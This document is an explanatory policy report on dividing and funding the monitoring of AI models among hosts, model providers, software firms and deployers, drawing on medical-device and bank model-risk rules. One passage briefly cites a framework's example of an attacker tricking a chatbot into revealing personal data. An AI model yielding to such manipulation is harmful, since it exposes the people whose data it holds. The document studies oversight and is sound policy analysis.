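ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors through its existing network for reporting device problems. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. This gives a hospital more than it would get from filing a report in a database, but reporting is voluntary and depends on somebody suspecting that the AI made an error.

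### Britain and the EU

In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval process towards real-world use. Harvey expects this to benefit patients and developers only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

Monitoring can be tied to a decision about whether to adopt a tool. Yesil reports that draft British guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the National Health Service instead of full adoption. Their developers would have a strong reason to help collect the data, because the tools must still win full adoption. ECRI's system creates no such incentive, since an American manufacturer keeps its authorisation whether or not hospitals join.

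In the EU, the AI Act's duties for medical devices won't apply until August 2028, but device law already requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a problem. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices on AI devices, scattered across national regulators' websites, and needed special software to collect them. Few hospitals would do the same, although seven of the recalled devices in the study appeared only on those websites.

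### Why a bank has to check its vendor's model

Bank supervisors make the organisation that uses a model responsible for validating and monitoring it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their guidance, usually called SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

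Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates how likely each borrower is to default. Someone has to validate the model, normally before the bank first uses it, by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The bank then keeps monitoring the model, because it can go wrong when customers, products or the economy change. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

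The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A lending manager who has already promised the board faster decisions would not be independent enough. Internal auditors check whether the validation is rigorous but don't repeat it. Government supervisors examine how well the bank manages its models. The employer in the hiring example may have no one to do this work except the person who bought the tool.

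Vendors often refuse to share a model's code, data or method. SR 26-2 accepts this but says the same principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the design and keep checking the results, with its own staff or outside help.

It can learn a good deal from results alone. Say the model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 100 defaults but gets 130. If borrowers default independently, the gap is about three times the typical random variation:

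$$\frac{130-100}{\sqrt{5{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.98}}\approx 3.0$$

That would be very unlikely if the model were accurate. But borrowers don't default independently in a recession, so the bank would have to check whether the economy explains the extra defaults before concluding that the model is inaccurate. It has to wait a year for the result, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The test can't show what is wrong inside the model either. Even so, the bank doesn't need the vendor's cooperation to raise its default estimates to match actual defaults, set stricter limits or stop using the model.

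### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine suitable controls for them through their general risk management instead. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to request information about how banks use such systems.

The exclusion makes more sense for some uses of language models than for others. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's summary of a loan file contains no estimate to compare with later defaults. But a bank could also ask a language model to score the loan file, and it could check those scores against defaults in the usual way. A hosted model needs this checking even more than a traditional vendor's model does, because the host may change it without notice. Banks now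 have almost no advice on language models, despite having detailed advice on traditional ones.

The guidance also has less force than its detail suggests. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC has also withdrawn the handbook booklet that helped examiners understand the old guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier framework. Large banks will probably keep their validation teams, but a bank that wants to cut costs now has a better argument for shrinking its team.

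The guidance also defines "model risk" narrowly, to cover only adverse financial consequences. If a model wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers, the bank's lost business and any lawsuits count as model risk, but the harm to the borrowers does not, though other laws forbid discrimination in lending. If a bank bought the hiring tool from the earlier example, SR 26-2 would exclude the language model behind it, and the guidance was not designed to protect rejected applicants anyway.

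### Who pays and who is too small to test

| | Medical devices in the US | Bank models in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the model | Mainly the manufacturer | The bank |
| Pays for checks | The manufacturer for reports and complaints, the hospital for local tests | The bank |
| Knows how the model works | The manufacturer | The vendor |
| Holds the outcomes | Hospitals | The bank |
| Small users | May get help from the vendor | Mostly outside the guidance |
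| Main weakness | Gradual failures seldom lead to reports | Generative AI is out of scope, and the guidance is not enforceable |

In both sectors, the organisation that has the outcome data is not the one that knows how the model works. A large bank can manage without that knowledge because it has enough borrowers to judge a model by its results, but a small bank has too few. With 200 loans and a predicted default rate of 2%, a small bank would expect four defaults. If the true rate were 30% higher, as in the earlier example, there would be about five on average, and the bank could not tell the difference from chance.

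The agencies deal with this mainly by expecting less of small banks. They consider SR 26-2 most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that the old guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. This saves small banks from paying for tests that would tell them little, but it doesn't give them another way to check their models. A small bank can hire an outside validator, who would still have only 200 loans to test unless the vendor or other banks supplied more data.

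The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals with few resources use outside help or the vendor's monitoring tools. A vendor's dashboard is cheap for the hospital, and the vendor knows best which measurements matter. But the vendor would be evaluating its own product, which the banking rule on effective challenge is meant to prevent. A small hospital could reduce this problem by keeping some labelled cases of its own and checking the dashboard's results against them.

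ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the growing burden on manufacturers to monitor their products after sale creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market for medical AI. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of a monitoring team over hundreds of hospitals, while a start-up with three customers can't. The ECRI contract is an exception to the usual arrangement, because the FDA is paying for measurements that many hospitals can use.

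Banks have no equivalent. If 50 banks buy the same credit model, each is supposed to validate it separately. Some of this repetition is useful because similar models can carry different risks at different banks, as SR 26-2 notes. But all 50 also have to try to understand the same undisclosed design, and under the guidance, a bank that finds a fault isn't expected to warn the vendor's other customers.

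## Proposals for sharing the work and its cost

Companies that build on the same language model repeat each other's checks, as banks do when they share a credit model, but these companies usually lack the validation staff that banks have. NIST's workshops did not settle how to divide the monitoring, but several organisations have proposed ways to do so.

### Four principles that point to different parties

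A duty to monitor could go to whoever has access to the information, whoever can do the work most cheaply, whoever creates the risk, or whoever suffers if nobody monitors. The fault used earlier to test EU law can illustrate these options. In that example, the host switches to a new version of the model on March 1, and the hiring tool's shortlisting rate for women falls from 40% to 30%.

| Principle | Who should report the new model | Who should notice the effect on women |
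|---|---|---|
| Access | Host | Employer |
| Lowest cost | Host | Software firm, using data from many employers |
| Creating the risk | Host and model provider | Software firm and employer |
| Suffering the harm | Rejected applicants | Rejected applicants |

The host knows about the switch without testing for it. The employer has the shortlists but would need months to tell whether the fall was due to chance. A software firm with many customers could tell within days if the employers shared the applicants' sex.

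It is harder to say who created the risk. The host switched the model, the model provider trained the new version, the software firm built its tool on an endpoint that could change, and the employer relied on the scores. The applicants have the best reason to look for the fault but no way to find it.

The principles conflict less if one party can do the work and another can pay for it. Access and cost are good reasons for choosing who runs a check, but responsibility for the risk is a better reason for deciding who pays, because a host that must pay for the retesting it causes will think harder before changing a model.

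### Naming one accountable party

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers. The cloud company protects the data centre, for example, and the customer decides which employees can log in. A customer that rents bare servers takes on more duties than one that buys a finished email service.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, extends this idea to AI in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Each layer has several components, and each component should have "exactly one accountable party", which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

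CoSAI's main example is a chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's known weakness to such tricks, and the platform company is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation using the chatbot is responsible for deciding what it could access. Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one.

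The framework works less well on the hiring fault. Everyone would know whom to contact once the fault was found, but the duties the framework assigns might not lead anyone to find it. The model provider must document changes and publish information about versions. The host's listed duties include security, uptime and notice of incidents, but not notice of a planned switch to another model. The employer is responsible for complying with its sector's rules, so it would probably have to deal with the fall in women's shortlisting, although it is poorly placed to notice it.

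CoSAI also has trouble following its own rule. For customers that rent bare servers, its summary table marks all five layers as both "customer-owned", meaning that the customer has full accountability, and "provider-managed", meaning that the provider owns and operates them. A customer and a cloud company could each cite the table to blame the other.

### Reports that show whether a company kept its promises

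A list of duties doesn't show whether anyone performed them. Cloud companies therefore give customers an assurance report, often a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the company's controls. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over several months and lists the controls that customers have to run themselves. BSA, a software trade group (2024), notes that independent cybersecurity audits are generally voluntary, but customers may ask for them, and some US states give legal protection to companies that follow recognised standards.

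In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang proposes similar reports for AI. Wang wants evidence from model companies, product companies, the businesses that use the products, and the teams that install them. Other schemes usually count the installers as part of the business, but installers can make important decisions themselves. In the hiring example, a contractor who connects the tool to the employer's records might also set the cut-off score.

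Suppose the host promises customers 14 days' notice before it changes a model. An auditor could pick 25 of the year's 50 changes at random from the host's internal records and check whether customers received notice of each. If the March 1 switch were the only change the host had failed to announce, the auditor would have a 50% chance of finding the omission. A host that never promised notice could probably get a clean report without giving any.

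One audit report can serve all the host's customers, who would otherwise have to send their own auditors. But the host would normally choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat. Even a good report would arrive months too late for the women rejected in March. Companies may also see little reason to buy a report, since Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assurance doesn't reflect its value. Cloud reports spread because customers asked for them, and large customers could ask for AI reports too.

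### Connecting what different parties know

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect and combine data on who uses a model, what people use it for and what harm follows, then connect the results to specific remedies. The data they suggest include usage by sector and location, the purpose of requests (such as CV screening), misuse statistics and incident reports.

With such data, officials could see that many hiring tools depended on the same endpoint. If women in several cities complained about different employers that spring, the officials could look for a common cause, which no single employer could do. Stein and colleagues' list includes the minutes a host is out of service but not the dates it changes a model. Hosts could supply those dates at very little cost, and without them officials would struggle to connect the complaints to March 1.

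Governments can request data or require companies to provide it. Britain's statistics office already receives combined payment data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary requests depend on goodwill, so the companies that respond may not be typical. Governments also need people who can act on the data. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

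Pratt and Tanjaya rely more on model providers in their proposal for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. They ask providers to publish usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and rule violations, and share user feedback. Application companies may be better placed to collect the usage data, and model providers to combine it.

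A recruiter would report the hiring fault to the software firm, which would check it and tell the model provider. If 20 hiring-tool companies did this, the provider might notice that all the reports began after customers moved to the new version. But somebody still has to notice the first problem, and the host that made the switch is outside this chain. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that hosts could coordinate feedback, but their contracts may not allow it.

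Providers adopted the easier parts of this scheme first. In November 2024, most of the 12 providers that Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed explained how to send feedback, but none systematically reported incidents to a third party. The 2026 edition tracks 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Partnership on AI rates progress on incidents and rule violations as moderate for the leading companies and limited for everyone else.

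Pratt and Tanjaya also recommend national monitoring bodies, with plans for incident tracking by March 2026 and for usage monitoring of the most capable or risky models by March 2027. They point to the US system that analyses a sample of police-reported car crashes. Sampling would also suit hiring tools, because officials could examine shortlists from a few hundred employers without collecting every applicant's CV.

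### What 1,000 deployers could share

All these schemes cost money, and some checks are much easier to share than others. One monitor can check whether an endpoint has changed and publish the result for everyone who uses it, since the answer is normally the same for all of them. Checking whether the model suits a particular job is harder to share, because that depends on the employer's applicants and requirements.

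Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring tools that run on one endpoint. Hourly text-only change detection costs $2.20 a year in model fees at GPT-4.1's prices. Assume that each employer, or a contractor it hires, also spends ten hours a year on setup and alarms, at $60 an hour. The total is

$$1{,}000\times(\$2.20+10\times\$60)=\$602{,}200$$

A public monitor might need 200 hours of work a year, because it would have to publish its results and answer hosts that disputed them. At the same hourly rate, it would cost about $12,000, or $12 per employer.

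Nobody has much reason to pay for it, however. If a warning service is worth $300 a year to each employer, no employer will spend $602 on its own monitor or $12,000 on a public one. Yet the public monitor would be worth $300,000 to all of them together. In general, if $b$ is the value to each of $n$ users and $C$ is the cost, the problem arises when

$$b<C<nb$$

Forty-one employers paying $300 each would cover the cost, but each would prefer that 41 others pay so that it could read the results for free. Companies and researchers run some public trackers, perhaps for publicity or to study the technology, but these can end when the money runs out, as DailyBench did after 40 days.

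Testing the tool on each employer's own cases costs far more. The routine described earlier came to $3,080 per employer in the first year, or $3.08 million for 1,000 employers. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* lists among the field's main difficulties that "bespoke, labour-intensive evaluations do not scale". But these tests matter most to the people affected, and Partnership on AI advises policymakers that assurance is "most critical at the systems level", meaning the finished system and not just the model inside it.

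Employers could still share part of the work. Suppose they fall into 20 groups of 50 with similar vacancies, and each group labels one set of 300 past applications for $1,200. Every employer then labels 60 of its own applications, for $160, to check that the group's result applies to it. The first test would cost $184,000 in total instead of $1.2 million. But an employer that finds no mistakes in its 60 cases can only rule out a failure rate above about 5%, while finding none in 300 would rule out a rate above about 1%.

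| Work in the first year | 1,000 employers separately | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the endpoint | $602,000 | $12,000 |
| First test on labelled cases | $1,200,000 | $184,000 |
| Monthly labelling | $1,680,000 | $1,680,000 |
| Retest after one change | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $3,682,000 | $2,076,000 |

Sharing saves about 98% of the cost of change detection but only 44% of the total cost. The staff hours and the number of groups are assumptions, but local testing would remain the largest cost for most reasonable values of both.

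The retest row also shows why a public monitor has to avoid false alarms. If every employer responds to one with a $200 retest, the retests cost $200,000 in total, more than 16 times the monitor's yearly budget. The monitor should therefore confirm each alarm with a larger test and ask the host for an explanation before it tells everyone to retest.

A dishonest host can recognise a single monitor more easily than 1,000 separate customers. The monitor could make this harder by sending its tests through volunteers' ordinary accounts, which would also help it detect whether the host was serving different versions of the model to different customers.

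### Who could pay for a public monitor

Other industries have solved this problem by pooling money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations.

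Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company could hire a lenient one.

The fund is meant for assessing models, but it could easily pay for monitoring endpoints as well. Hourly tests of 1,000 endpoints would cost about $2,200 a year in model fees. With two full-time staff at an assumed $150,000 each, the total would be about $302,000. The smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's estimate is about 33 times that amount.

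The comparison with boilers is imperfect because a brewery owner had good reason to fear an explosion, whereas a host may lose nothing when a hiring tool rejects women unfairly. A company could also leave a voluntary fund after an embarrassing result. A compulsory levy on hosts would be more reliable, and would include hosts that run other companies' models and might never join a fund for leading developers.

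### Objections to sharing the duties

Dividing a duty among four companies may leave each of them assuming that another is doing it. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party helps, but listing a party as accountable is little evidence that it did the work. Kim and colleagues also assign responsibilities to each party at each stage of a system's life, and then interview the people involved to find out whether they fulfilled them. The companies should also name someone to receive each warning, because a host can publish a clear notice that nobody at the software firm reads.

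Contracts may also shift the risk to customers. In an article for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and governance professionals, ShanShan Pa compares the model provider to a car manufacturer and the customer to a driver. The provider may disclaim the accuracy of outputs, while the customer has to check and take responsibility for them. That is reasonable when a recruiter ignores the tool's instructions, but less so when the host changes the model, because the customer doesn't expect the change.

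CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts, so a powerful host could accept a duty but exclude liability for neglecting it. The business that deals with the public may end up paying. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. A small software firm has little power to negotiate a large host's terms, so a legal duty to announce changes, which contracts could not remove, would protect it better.

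Small deployers would also struggle with the paperwork. CoSAI's plan begins with 30 days of assessment and 90 days of implementation, and its model committee has an executive sponsor and a leader for each of the five layers. Many small employers don't have six people to spare. Even the local testing routine can be too much. An employer that gets 500 applications a year and labels 40 a month would carefully read almost all of them, so it would have little reason to keep using the tool.

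Such an employer should leave the technical checks to the software firm but insist on seeing the results. The firm could also test the tool on pooled cases from similar employers. Like a small hospital with a vendor's dashboard, the employer should still check the results against a few labelled cases of its own and keep a record of complaints.

The last objection is that disclosure exposes trade secrets. Stein and colleagues accept that usage figures by sector could show competitors where to look for business, but add that limited publication might encourage useful competition. A company could give detailed figures to a government agency and publish only totals. Stein and colleagues also warn of conflicts between commercial interests and public safety where governments promised companies full confidentiality. The objection is much weaker against announcing that a model has changed, because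 a host can do that without revealing its customers, its prices or how it trained the new version.

### Notices, fixed versions and log probabilities

Hosts could make monitoring much easier without waiting for a new institution.

| Remedy | Main cost to the host | What it would do about the hiring fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A little staff time | Lets the software firm compare both versions before March 1 | Accidental faults and changes the host doesn't mention |
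| Fixed versions | Chips to run old models | Keeps the tool on the old model until the firm moves it | Changes to chips and serving software |
| Log probabilities | Possible exposure of a closed model's design | Helps outsiders detect the switch soon after it happens | The cause, and the effect on women |

Advance notice would help the software firm most for the least money. If the old version is still running, the firm can compare the two versions' decisions in about five hours of a recruiter's time, so two weeks' notice should be enough. A useful notice would give the date and kind of change, the endpoint, and how long the old version will remain available.

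A fixed version gives the firm more time, but somebody has to pay for the hardware that runs it. Suppose an old model needs eight chips at $3 an hour each. Keeping it available all year costs $210,240, or about $210 per customer if 1,000 customers use it and $21,024 if only ten do. A host can therefore reasonably retire a version that few people use, or charge them more to keep it. A fixed version also keeps its known faults, so a firm that never upgrades could continue to expose applicants to a bias that the model provider has already corrected in a newer version.

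Access to log probabilities saves less money than it once did, because the text-only method costs only about $2 more per endpoint per year. It is still valuable on endpoints where that method finds no suitable prompts.

They would also help outsiders check whether hosts announce their changes. In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues detected changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. A third host, Together AI, had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers suspect that the other two made a similar switch, but they could only infer this from Together AI's changelog.
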